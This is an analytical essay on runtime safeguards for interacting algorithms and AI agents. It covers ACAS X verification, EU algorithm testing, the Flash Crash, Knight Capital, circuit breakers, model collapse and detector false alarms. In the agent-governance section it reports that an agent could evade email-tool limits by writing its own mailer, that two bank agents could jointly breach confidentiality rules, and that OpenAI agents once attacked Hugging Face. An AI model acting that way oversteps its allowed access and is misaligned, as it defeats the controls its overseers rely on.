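The FAA developed ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, as a successor to TCAS. It chooses its advice mainly from a huge table of scores computed in advance. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) proves which advice is safe in which situations, meaning that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

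Suppose two aircraft approach each other head-on at the same altitude, and ACAS X advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet a minute or more, which is 25 feet a second. If the pilot starts from level flight and accelerates upwards at rate a to a climbing speed v, the height gained after t seconds is

vt − v²/(2a).

This applies once the aircraft has reached speed v. If v is 25 feet a second and the acceleration a is a quarter of gravity, the aircraft gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds. If the pilot also takes five seconds to react, the advice is safe only if the aircraft are at least 10.6 seconds apart. Climbing faster than advised increases the distance between them, so the calculation holds for every pilot who follows the advice.

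The full theorem has the same structure as the proof about the server. As *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates it, the aircraft will never collide if they start in a safe situation and the system issues new advice only where that advice is safe. Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the other aircraft flies straight at a constant vertical speed and that the pilot obeys the advice within a set time.

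They then used the theorem to check the table's advice in 648 billion situations, using a development version of the table. Some advice was not safe if the pilot followed it indefinitely, but ACAS X could often correct it later. Even allowing for one correction, they found between 32 million and 899 million situations, depending on how they expected pilots to react, in which the table's advice failed the test and other advice would have passed. This is at most 0.14% of the total, but it isn't the probability of an accident, because some situations are much more common than others and advice that fails the test may still be safe.

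In one case, two aircraft would have passed safely if neither had changed course, but ACAS X's advice, "do not climb", would have brought them too close together unless the system changed it in time. The developers had independently found this fault through simulation and were already correcting it.

Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer's *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops the assumption that the other aircraft flies straight. It treats the encounter as a game in which the other pilot may make the worst possible choices, and proves that under certain conditions one's own aircraft can always escape. The proof can cover a pilot who descends after being told to climb, as the Tupolev's crew did. However, the other aircraft's acceleration must stay within a known limit, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more manoeuvrable aircraft.

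### Testing a trading algorithm before it goes live

Trading firms don't tell one another how their algorithms work, so regulators have to rely on tests. In the European Union, Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 has set out these tests since January 2018. Before a firm uses a new or substantially changed algorithm, it must run conformance tests to check that the algorithm works correctly with the exchange's systems and data. It must also test, away from the live market, that the algorithm doesn't behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. When the firm first uses the algorithm in the live market, it must set limits, for example on the number and value of orders.

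As part of a yearly review, the firm must run stress tests to check that its systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume it reached in the previous six months. Exchanges must provide simulations for their members, including ones of disorderly markets.

These tests can catch an algorithm that misreads prices or fails under heavy traffic. They don't require a firm to test its algorithm with its competitors' algorithms, which are secret. A firm can replay yesterday's market, but yesterday's orders don't respond to the new algorithm. Bordeebook's pricing rule on Amazon, for example, would have passed a test against a recording in which profnath's price never changed, because the danger came from profnath's responses. Exchanges rely on automatic shutoffs for such cases.

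### Do these conditions hold for AI agents?

The successes were easier because the parties were known, followed common rules, had few possible actions, and controlled updates. Whether AI agents meet these conditions depends on who is in charge. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents that belong to one organisation, agents from several organisations that accept common rules, and agents on the open internet.

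| Condition | One organisation | Several organisations with common rules | Open internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known parties | Usually | If someone checks who joins | Often not |
| Common rules | The owner can set them | Yes | Few beyond the law and each website's terms |
| Few possible actions | If the owner restricts the agents' tools | If the rules restrict what members' agents can do | No |
| Controlled updates | Mostly, though an outside company may supply the model | If members must report and test changes | No |

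Even one organisation can find it hard to limit what its agents do. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that an agent able to write code could avoid the restrictions on the official email tool by writing its own program for sending email. The paper also describes two agents at a bank, one that advises clients and may see confidential deals, and another that trades and must not learn about them. If the advising agent reads about a deal and then gives the trading agent a task, the two together may break the rule although each has stayed within its own permissions. As with Ben's blocked number, nobody could find the conflict by testing either one alone.

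The proposed solution resembles the telephone networks' feature manager. A separate program would check each action before an agent takes it, using a record of what all the organisation's agents have already done. The proposal has no experimental results yet, and competing organisations are unlikely to share such records.

Kaptein and colleagues also mention work by Bhardwaj (2026) on behavioural contracts that agents keep with a certain probability. Assume-guarantee reasoning is weaker with such contracts. If 20 agents each independently keep their contract in 99% of tasks, all 20 will keep theirs in only about 82% of tasks.

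### Common messages without common behaviour

Developers have agreed on common formats for agents' messages. The Model Context Protocol sets a format for telling an agent what a tool does and what inputs it accepts, and for returning the tool's results. Agent2Agent, which Google introduced in 2025, covers exchanges between agents. Each agent publishes a card listing its skills and address, accepts tasks from other agents, and reports whether each task is in progress, complete or failed.

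Neither protocol determines how an agent will behave. Agent2Agent is designed to let agents work together without revealing their memory, tools or reasoning. In the Model Context Protocol, a tool can be labeled read-only, but the 2025 specification warns developers not to trust such labels unless they trust the source.

Suppose two agents are arranging a meeting. One is told to insist on the morning, the other on the afternoon, and each answers every proposal with a new one. The exchange could continue until somebody stops it, even if every message is valid. Calder and colleagues warned in 2002 that standard message formats would not prevent feature interactions. Developers would also have to specify what each service does, which is much harder.

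When one TCAS unit signals that its aircraft will pass above, the other must choose to pass below, and the designers specified how quickly a pilot should respond. A marketplace could set similarly strict rules for simple tasks. In an auction, for example, it could allow an agent only to make, raise or withdraw a bid, and its software could reject any bid above the limit set by the agent's owner, whatever model the agent runs on. It is much harder to specify in advance everything an agent negotiating a contract may offer or accept.

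## How fast must a response be, and can people respond in time?

If nobody has ruled out a harmful interaction in advance, someone or something has to stop it after it starts. The time available depends on how fast the harm grows.

If a disturbance grows exponentially at rate a, it will be e^(aτ) times its original size when a response arrives after a delay τ. The two booksellers' rules on Amazon multiplied the price by 1.268 each round, so a was ln 1.268, or about 0.238 per round. A seller had ln 10/0.238, or about 9.7 rounds, to step in before the price reached ten times its starting level. That is almost ten days at one round a day, but less than a second at ten rounds a second.

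Saving time lowers the price more when the delay is long. Cutting the delay from 20 rounds to 10 reduces the price at the time of response from 116 times its starting level to 11 times, while cutting it from two rounds to one reduces the price only from 1.6 times its starting level to 1.3 times.

### Correcting with old information

Stopping an algorithm takes one action, but keeping a system near a target takes repeated corrections, and a delay can make the corrections themselves harmful. In the simplest model, a deviation x from the target grows at rate a. A controller pushes back with strength k, in proportion to what the deviation was a time τ ago:

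dx/dt = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

Any k greater than a brings the deviation back to zero if there is no delay. A delay means that k must also stay below an upper limit, because a controller that is too strong keeps pushing after the deviation has disappeared. This creates a new deviation in the opposite direction, and the swings get bigger.

The mathematician N. D. Hayes worked out in 1950 when equations of this kind are stable. At the upper limit for k, the deviation swings back and forth forever at a constant size. If the swing has angular frequency ω, the equation requires k cos(ωτ) = a and k sin(ωτ) = ω. Dividing the second condition by the first and writing θ for ωτ gives

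tan θ/θ = 1/(aτ).

For angles between 0 and 90 degrees, tan θ is greater than θ, so the left side is greater than 1. The equation therefore has a solution only if aτ is less than 1. The upper limit for k is then a/cos θ.

| aτ | Growth during the delay | Values of k that work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.28 times | Between a and 5.66a |
| 0.5 | 1.65 times | Between a and 2.54a |
| 0.9 | 2.46 times | Between a and 1.17a |
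| 1 or more | 2.72 times or more | None |

For the book prices, aτ reaches 1 at a delay of 4.2 rounds. Someone trying to hold the price steady with this kind of correction would need to respond within 4.2 days at one round a day, or within 0.42 seconds at ten rounds a second. Most people take about 0.2 seconds just to press a button in response to a light.

This calculation is only an illustration. The booksellers' prices moved in steps, and their owners could switch the rules off. Profnath did so after perhaps seven weeks, when aτ was about 12, and the spiral ended at once. A late shutdown can still stop a spiral, but it can't undo the harm already done. Controllers that also use a model of the system, or respond to how fast the deviation is changing, can cope with longer delays than the simple controller assumed here.

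Some disturbances are dangerous because they are sudden. Chiodo and Müller imagine several electricity companies that each switch on their customers' car chargers and appliances when demand is lowest. If every company's software picks 2 a.m., the load jumps all at once. British grid operators cope with a similar surge, when viewers put the kettle on after a popular television programme, because they can check the broadcast schedule and have extra power ready. Operators have no such schedule for the chargers, though the companies could agree to stagger the starting times.

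### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares lost almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and soon recovered most of the loss. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the SEC and the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) quotes it at length and adds an analysis of over 15,000 trading accounts.

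Both focus on the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. All times are Eastern.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings |
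| 2:45:28 | Fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders remain, under 1% of the morning's level, and the exchange's software pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price stabilises and begins to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds take place at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the drop |

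The fund's program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price. Its designers presumably took heavy trading as a sign of plenty of buyers. But high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, were passing the same contracts back and forth. They traded 27,000 contracts in those 14 seconds, about half of the total of roughly 55,000, but added only 200 to their holdings. Under the 9% rule, the fund's program would respond to that total by selling about 5,000 more contracts.

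This creates a feedback loop. Suppose that each contract the program sells changes hands six times, including the first sale. The program's sales and the resales then add 6 × 9%, or 54%, of each minute's volume to the next minute's. If all other trading stays constant, total volume levels off at 1/(1 − 0.54), or about 2.2, times that other trading, and the program sells more than twice as fast as it would without the loop. Volume would grow without limit only if each contract changed hands more than 11 times.

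The pause came from a safeguard against chains of stop orders, which are orders to sell once the price falls to a certain level. One such sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. The safeguard was set to pause trading when such a chain would move the E-mini by more than six index points, or about 0.6%. For five seconds, traders could place, change or cancel orders but not trade. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction.

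Five seconds is too short for people at a company to discuss a response, but long enough for traders' programs to send new buy orders. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though we can't tell from a single event what would have happened without it. The pause covered only the E-mini, and many individual shares kept falling after 2:45. This is one reason regulators use market-wide halts.

### Who or what caused the crash?

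The CFTC and SEC emphasise the large sale at a time when traders were already nervous. Kirilenko and colleagues agree that the usual intermediaries could not absorb the selling. In the minutes before the crash, institutions wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other institutions wanted to buy. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and smaller market makers never held more than 1,500.

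Kirilenko and colleagues also find that high-frequency traders behaved the same way during the crash as on ordinary days, when they tended to buy as prices rose and sell as prices fell. Just before the pause, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts while the price dropped further. A monitor that looked for unusual behaviour by individual high-frequency traders might therefore have found nothing wrong.

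The two accounts are not independent. The official report relied partly on an early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis, and all four authors had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors.

Others disagree about the large sale. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's program was not pushing the price down because it never sent orders that would trade immediately at the current price. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the fund's trades, found that half its orders were market orders, which do trade immediately. They argue that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara found signs that, hours before the crash, trading was already abnormal, which would make the large sale the last of several problems.

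In 2015, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with placing large sell orders that he planned to cancel. The CFTC considered him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between sellers and buyers. Chiodo and Müller call him a partial trigger. The evidence supports little more than that, since he had allegedly used the same methods since 2009 without causing a crash on this scale.

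These explanations could each be partly true. The sale had been running for 13 minutes when the exchange paused trading, which matters more for response time. The fund's staff could have stopped their own program during that time, but they had designed it to ignore the price. No human supervisor could have done much in the last 15 seconds before the pause.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost over $460 million on the morning of 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

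Knight had stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. Power Peg originally counted how many shares it had bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a service the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The new code used the same on-off setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician installed the new code on seven servers but missed the eighth, and Knight had no procedure for checking the installation.

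When customers' orders for the new service arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran the old Power Peg code. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the server received no signal to stop, so it kept sending orders.

- **8:01 a.m.** A Knight system began sending e-mails that mentioned the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
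- **9:30 a.m.** The market opened. Senior staff saw large holdings building up in an account for trades that the system couldn't match to customers' orders, but they couldn't quickly find out where the trades came from.
- **During the next 45 minutes.** Technicians looked for the fault while the system continued trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made those servers run Power Peg too.

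By the end, the program had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight had bought $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and sold $3.15 billion of others. In 37 stocks, it accounted for more than half of all trading while the price moved by more than 10%, so other investors also traded at the wrong prices.

Unlike the book prices, this error didn't need exponential growth to be ruinous. Knight's unwanted holdings grew by an average of $148 million a minute, and its eventual loss works out at about $10 million for each minute of delay. (Chiodo and Müller put the trades at $29 million a minute, which is too low to fit the SEC's figures.)

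People at Knight could have responded in time. They had 89 minutes between the first e-mail and the opening of the market at 9:30, and turning off one server would have been enough. Even after the market opened, they spent most of the time diagnosing the fault. Knight had no instructions telling technicians when to disconnect a faulty system before they understood the fault. According to the SEC, a second person checking the installation could have prevented the event.

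Knight's main tool for monitoring risk also depended on people. It sent no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them. When trading was heavy, it fell behind and its figures were wrong. The account where the trades were accumulating had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to any system that could block orders. At their average rate of growth, the holdings would have passed the limit in about one second.

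Chiodo and Müller suggest that a shutoff triggered by more than $1 million of trading a minute could have saved the company. That threshold would probably have been much too low, because the program normally handled at least 1% of American share trading. If the whole market trades $200 billion in a 6.5-hour day, 1% is about $5 million a minute. Comparing the orders entering the program with those leaving it, a check the SEC also mentions, would have caught the error without stopping normal business.

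### Price moves faster than a person can react

In *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time* (2013), Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for crashes and spikes in American share prices that happened within 1.5 seconds. They counted a crash when a share's price fell at least ten times in a row without rising and lost more than 0.8%. A spike was the same in the other direction. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes between January 2006 and February 2011, or about 14 per trading day across the whole market.

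The statistical pattern of the events changed when they lasted less than about a second. Johnson and colleagues compared this threshold with the roughly 0.65 seconds a chess grandmaster needs to notice a threat to the king. They suggested that people drop out of the market at these speeds, leaving groups of competing algorithms that often act on the same strategy. Chiodo and Müller quote the paper's finding that the events became more common around the 2008 financial crisis.

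The count shows that prices often move faster than people can respond, but interacting algorithms may not have caused the moves. One large order can produce ten price changes by itself if it uses up all the offers at one price, then those at the next, and so on. *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes* (2017) found that in at least 60% of events, a single order accounted for the largest part of the price change. Large orders were also more common during the financial crisis, which could explain why the events were too.

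*High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) attributes these crashes in large part to trading rules. American law generally protects customers from getting a worse price on one exchange than the best one displayed elsewhere. But one type of order lets a trader sweep through several prices on a single exchange without waiting for the others. Under this explanation, the crashes result partly from how regulators divided trading among many exchanges.

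The definition also has a weakness, because low-priced shares meet it more easily. American share prices usually change by at least one cent, so ten falls in a row take at least 10 cents off the price, which is more than 0.8% for any share below $12.50. Share prices fell sharply in 2008, which put more shares below $12.50 and could have increased the count even if traders had behaved as before.

Cheng Gao and Bruce Mizrach studied a longer period, from 1993 to 2011, and found breakdowns in market quality in every year. These became less common after the trading rules changed in the mid-2000s, except during the financial crisis. They used a different measure from Johnson and colleagues, so the two results don't directly contradict each other, but faster trading has not simply meant more breakdowns.

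Human reaction time is a firm limit in all these cases, and it applies outside finance too. Chiodo and Müller note that a self-driving car can get into a collision in less than 0.2 seconds. Nobody watching from a control room could prevent that, even with a perfect view of the road.

### When too many alarms arrive at once

A team that responds quickly to a single alarm can still fall hours behind when many arrive. Suppose it can clear 50 alarms an hour and 60 arrive. The backlog grows by 10 an hour, so after six hours 60 alarms are waiting and a new one waits 72 minutes. The wait keeps growing as long as alarms arrive faster than the team can clear them. If arrivals then fall to 40 an hour, the team needs another six hours to catch up.

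Delays become serious even before the team reaches its limit, because alarms arrive irregularly. In the standard single-queue model, where arrivals and handling times are random, the average time from when an alarm arrives to when it is cleared is 1/(capacity − arrival rate).

| Alarms per hour | Average time until cleared, at a capacity of 50 per hour |
|---|---|
| 25 | 2.4 minutes |
| 40 | 6 minutes |
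| 45 | 12 minutes |
| 49 | 1 hour |
| 50 or more | No limit |

If a team is already busy 98% of the time, two more alarms an hour are enough to make it fall permanently behind. The queue of expired leases after the AWS outage behaved similarly, except that a program handled the requests and the failed ones returned to the queue.

Waymo's remote staff could not keep up with requests from its driverless taxis on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. The cars could treat a junction with dark lights as one where everyone has to stop, but they sometimes sent a request to a remote employee to confirm that it was safe to continue. Waymo wrote a few days later that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. So many requests arrived at about the same time that a backlog formed, which left some cars waiting and added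 to the traffic jams. Waymo temporarily suspended the service.

Staffing for an average day fails when a power cut makes many cars ask for help at the same time. If one in ten of the 7,000 crossings had led to a request, spread evenly over eight hours, there would have been about 88 requests an hour. Two people could have kept up if each request took a minute. To see the effect of a surge, take an invented example in which 1,000 cars normally each need one minute of help every ten hours. That makes 100 minutes of work an hour, which two people can handle. If an emergency makes each car ask every ten minutes, the work rises to 6,000 minutes an hour, which would take 100 people.

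A car waiting for a response can also lead to more requests. If it blocks a junction, the cars behind it may get stuck and send requests too. Waymo didn't report whether this happened, but it did say that the delays contributed to congestion.

The company described the confirmation requests as a precaution from an earlier stage, when it had fewer cars. Its main remedy was to give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could make more decisions without confirmation. This shortens the queue, but people check fewer decisions. Hiring more staff would avoid that trade-off, but the extra staff would be idle on most days. Sorting requests by urgency would help the most dangerous cases, though the rest would wait longer.

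### Loops that are too slow to notice

People have months to respond to some feedback, but they don't notice it. OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and harm that builds up over years can be much harder to detect.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues studied one such loop, model collapse, in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024). They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to write new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated this for several generations. In one example, a passage about medieval church architecture had become a list of differently coloured jackrabbits by the ninth generation.

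Part of the cause is that rare subjects disappear by chance. If 1% of texts mention a subject and a model learns from 100 random texts, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none will mention it. Later models then can't learn about it from that model's output. The average text may still look normal, so a company that tests only typical questions won't notice the loss.

Later research found that the outcome depends heavily on whether developers keep the original data. In a simplified example, a program estimates the average height of a population from 100 people, and heights in the population have a standard deviation of 10 cm. Its estimate will typically be off by about 1 cm. The program then generates 100 heights around that estimate, and the next program estimates the average from those alone. Each generation adds a new error of about 1 cm. These errors can go in either direction and partly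 cancel, so after 100 generations the typical error is about √100 × 1 cm, or 10 cm.

Now suppose each program keeps all the earlier data and adds the invented heights to it. The second generation's new error affects only half of the data, the third's only a third, and so on. After 100 generations, the typical error is

√(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/10,000) ≈ 1.28 cm,

and it stays at about 1.28 cm however many generations follow. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues proved a similar limit for a common statistical method in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). In their experiments with language and image models, errors grew when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to them.

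Shumailov and colleagues also found that the damage was much smaller when they kept 10% of the original data. Their main experiment is a worst case, because developers don't normally discard everything people wrote. The 10% result weakens Chiodo and Müller's claim that no measures exist to deal with the problem. Chiodo and Müller also date the problem's discovery to 2024, but Shumailov and colleagues released a first version of their paper in May 2023.

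Keeping old data doesn't remove every concern. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, argues that even a small share of artificial data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. This is milder than text turning into nonsense, but it could still be expensive. Old data also can't teach a model about recent events. Developers at least have time to test each new model on a fixed set of unusual subjects and compare the results with those of earlier models before releasing it.

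People can also be part of a slow loop. Chiodo and Müller describe a social media algorithm that recommends slightly more distressing videos because a user keeps watching them, while the user gradually gets used to them. The algorithm is doing what its designers intended, and the user may not feel that anything has changed. An alarm for sudden changes would not go off, because each day's videos are much like those of the day before. To detect the drift, the platform operator would have to compare the user's current videos with those from several months earlier.

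## Do automatic shutoffs solve the problem of speed?

An automatic shutoff halts or slows an algorithm, or a whole market, when a measured value crosses a preset limit, without waiting for a person. It doesn't require a full view of the environment or a forecast. A bookseller who sets a maximum price of $100 doesn't need to know that another pricing program exists or why prices are rising. The software only has to compare two numbers, which takes a tiny fraction of a second.

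Chiodo and Müller suggest that it may be necessary to require automatic shutoffs for algorithms that interact with others. They point to nuclear reactors, where absorbing rods drop into the core if the reaction speeds up dramatically, because operators couldn't respond in time. An algorithm's shutoff could respond to unusually fast or large-scale activity, or to a sudden change in output, such as a self-driving car starting to swerve. The shutoff would only have to contain the fault until people can fix it.

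### Choosing what to limit

Chiodo and Müller suggest a cut-off of $1 million of trades a minute for the broker Knight Capital. This would probably have been too low even for the one program that failed, which normally traded perhaps $5 million a minute. Knight as a whole handled a tenth of American share trading, or about $51 million a minute if the market trades $200 billion a day, so a firm-wide limit of $1 million would have stopped its trading just over a second into every ordinary day.

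A higher limit on the firm's total trading would not have worked well either. By the SEC's figures, the fault added about $148 million a minute, which would have brought the total to about four times the average. Trading is heavier around the open and close, so a limit low enough to catch the fault quickly might also have halted normal trading on a busy morning.

Limiting the faulty program alone would have been easier. A limit of $50 million a minute would have left plenty of room for busy days and still tripped after about 20 seconds, when Knight might have lost $3 million or $4 million.

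A shutoff works even better when it limits something that is normally close to zero, such as the value of trades that match no customer's order. Harmful activity then looks very different from harmless activity, so the exact limit matters much less.

### From one firm to the whole market

A trading firm's software can check every order before sending it and reject any that would break a limit on price, size or total holdings. A kill switch cancels all the firm's waiting orders and blocks new ones. It can't reverse completed trades, so the firm still owns whatever it has bought and may have to sell at a loss.

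American exchanges can also pause trading in a single share or fund. Moise and Flaherty (2017), in *“Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan and Associated Events*, describe how this works:

1. Computers calculate the average trade price over the previous five minutes. This becomes the reference price, which changes only when the average has moved by at least 1%.
2. They set a band around the reference price, and nobody may trade outside it. If the reference price is $100 and the band is 5%, the lowest permitted price is $95.
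3. If the cheapest offer to sell drops to $95 and the best bid is below that, a 15-second countdown starts. Trading continues as usual if buyers accept all the offers at $95 or the sellers withdraw them in time.
4. Otherwise, the share's main exchange declares a five-minute pause on all markets, then restarts trading with an auction.

Slow falls don't trigger these pauses, because the reference price follows the market down. If a share loses 0.5% a minute, its five-minute average is only about 1.3% above the current price, and the 1% rule can widen that gap by about another 1%. The price never reaches a 5% band, even though it falls by 26% in an hour.

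Such a fall can trigger a market-wide halt because the rule compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges, FINRA and advisers from financial firms, explains the current rule. A fall of 7% halts trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends the trading day. The first two limits don't apply from 3:25 p.m. onwards.

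The exchanges arrived at these limits by trial and error. In October 1997 the first limit was a drop of 350 points in the Dow Jones index, which by then was only 4.54%. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. When the index reached the limit, trading stopped for half an hour. Prices fell again when it resumed, and a second limit closed the market early. The exchanges then raised the lowest limit to 10%, which was too high to stop the 9% plunge in the Flash Crash of 2010. They later lowered it to 7%.

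Single-security pauses are much more common than market-wide halts. Moise and Flaherty studied a period of less than four months and found at least one pause among large companies' shares and heavily traded funds on 18% of days, and among other securities every day. Most countdowns to a pause ended within 15 seconds without one.

After a pause, prices tended to return to the earlier band. Moise and Flaherty take this as a sign that many pauses followed a temporary shortage of orders rather than important news. The pauses may have worked by giving buyers time to return, or prices might have recovered anyway. The number of cancelled trades, a rough measure of obvious pricing errors, was no lower than under the earlier, simpler system of pauses.

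### 1,278 pauses in one day

Before American markets opened on 24 August 2015, the largest fund tracking the S&P 500 was trading more than 5% below Friday's close, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Prices fell sharply again after the opening. There were 1,278 trading pauses that day. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,058 of them were in 327 exchange-traded products and 220 were in other securities. Those 327 products averaged more than three pauses each, while 80% of all exchange-traded products had none.

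Most exchange-traded products are funds that own a collection of shares and whose own shares trade on an exchange. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. They can't do this reliably if some of the holdings aren't trading. That morning many shares had not yet started trading on the New York Stock Exchange, and others were paused.

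WisdomTree's *ETFs reflecting on August 24 one year on* says repeated pauses made ETFs' holdings hard to value. WisdomTree sells ETFs, so it had an interest in blaming the pause rules, but the explanation makes sense. Gerig and Murphy's *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015* identifies an earlier problem, finding that funds paused after trading surged while orders were being withdrawn from the market. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* quotes one critic who thought five minutes was too short for the underlying markets to settle, so some funds quickly paused again.

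Even if a shutoff needs only one measurement, that measurement has to be current. The market-wide halt did not take effect because the index used to measure the fall was partly out of date. The SEC staff's summary, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces, puts the S&P 500 fund's lowest price at 7.8% below Friday's close, but the official index fell by only 5.2%. The index mainly used prices from each company's main exchange, and by 9:35 the New York Stock Exchange had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies. For the rest, the index still used Friday's prices.

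### China's four-day experiment

China introduced automatic market-wide trading halts at the start of 2016. A 5% move in the CSI 300 share index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day, according to *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016) from BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute.

The rule closed the market on its first day, Monday 4 January. Shine's *Share trade halts after 7% plunge* reports that the first pause began at 1:12 p.m. and the market closed at 1:33. Excluding the pause, the last two percentage points of the fall took about six minutes. On Thursday the first pause came at 9:42 a.m., according to Shine's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated market’s plunge* (2016). Trading resumed 15 minutes later and lasted about two more minutes. Excluding the pause, the whole trading day lasted 14 minutes, according to the World Economic Forum's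 *What just happened to China’s stock markets?* (2016).

The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said it had amplified volatility. The limits were tight. BOFIT notes that the same rule would have suspended trading 20 times during the previous summer. After the first pause, investors knew that a further fall of only two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day.

However, investors had other reasons to sell. *China stocks tank, triggers circuit breaker* (Sweeney and Shen, 2016) mentions weak economic data on the Monday, and a six-month ban on sales by major shareholders was about to expire. The market might have fallen sharply even without the rule, though probably not in 14 minutes.

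### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) present a model in which the prospect of an automatic trading halt pushes prices down. Investors can't sell during a halt, even if bad news arrives, so some sell beforehand. The price then has to fall further to attract buyers, which makes a halt more likely and gives others a reason to sell. Economists call this feedback loop the magnet effect.

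Their data on E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020 fit the model. As the market approached a limit, prices moved more violently, large drops became more likely and trading increased. But a market close to its limit has already fallen a long way, and markets are turbulent during large falls even without a limit, so the data alone don't isolate the limit's effect.

In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the American rule halted the market four times in eight trading days.

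| Date | Start of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had calmed the market and that there was no evidence of a magnet effect, a rush to sell before a halt, at the 7% or 13% limits. It argued that prices had settled at levels unrelated to either limit. This is weak evidence, because traders can rush to sell before a halt whether or not prices fall further afterwards. On 16 March the halt came one second after the opening, so traders had no time to sell ahead of it. The market approached the limit gradually only on 18 March, over about two hours.

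Findings from other studies of the four halts are mixed. WFE, the international association of exchanges, found that traders tended to hold back just before a halt and that prices were steadier afterwards. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices were more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts supported purchases of the shares that had fallen most. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that Chen thinks the market would probably have been fine without the halts.

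The evidence on price limits for single securities varies by market. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reviews studies that found a magnet effect in Taiwan and Korea, and a study of American bond futures that found prices tended to reverse instead. Design probably matters too. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* finds that, in theory, a halt triggered by volatility instead of the price level weakens the magnet effect. Chen recommends setting wider limits in markets that normally move more, and looking for signs of disorderly trading as well as falling prices.

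The halts in March 2020 were also partly manual. Staff at the futures exchange heard about each halt on a conference call and then manually stopped trading. This took about a minute each time, and roughly 4,400 contracts were traded during these delays over the four days.

### How often would an accurate detector be wrong?

A shutoff based on a price limit only has to compare the price with a set threshold. When no single number measures the harm, the shutoff has to rely on a detector that estimates whether something is wrong. If failures are rare enough, most of the detector's alarms will be false, even if it is very accurate.

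Suppose AI agents in a marketplace attempt a million tasks a day, 10 of them harmful, and a detector stops 99% of the harmful tasks and 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day, it will stop about 10 harmful tasks and 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one stop in a thousand will be justified.

| Harmless tasks wrongly stopped | False alarms a day | Share of stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|
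| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
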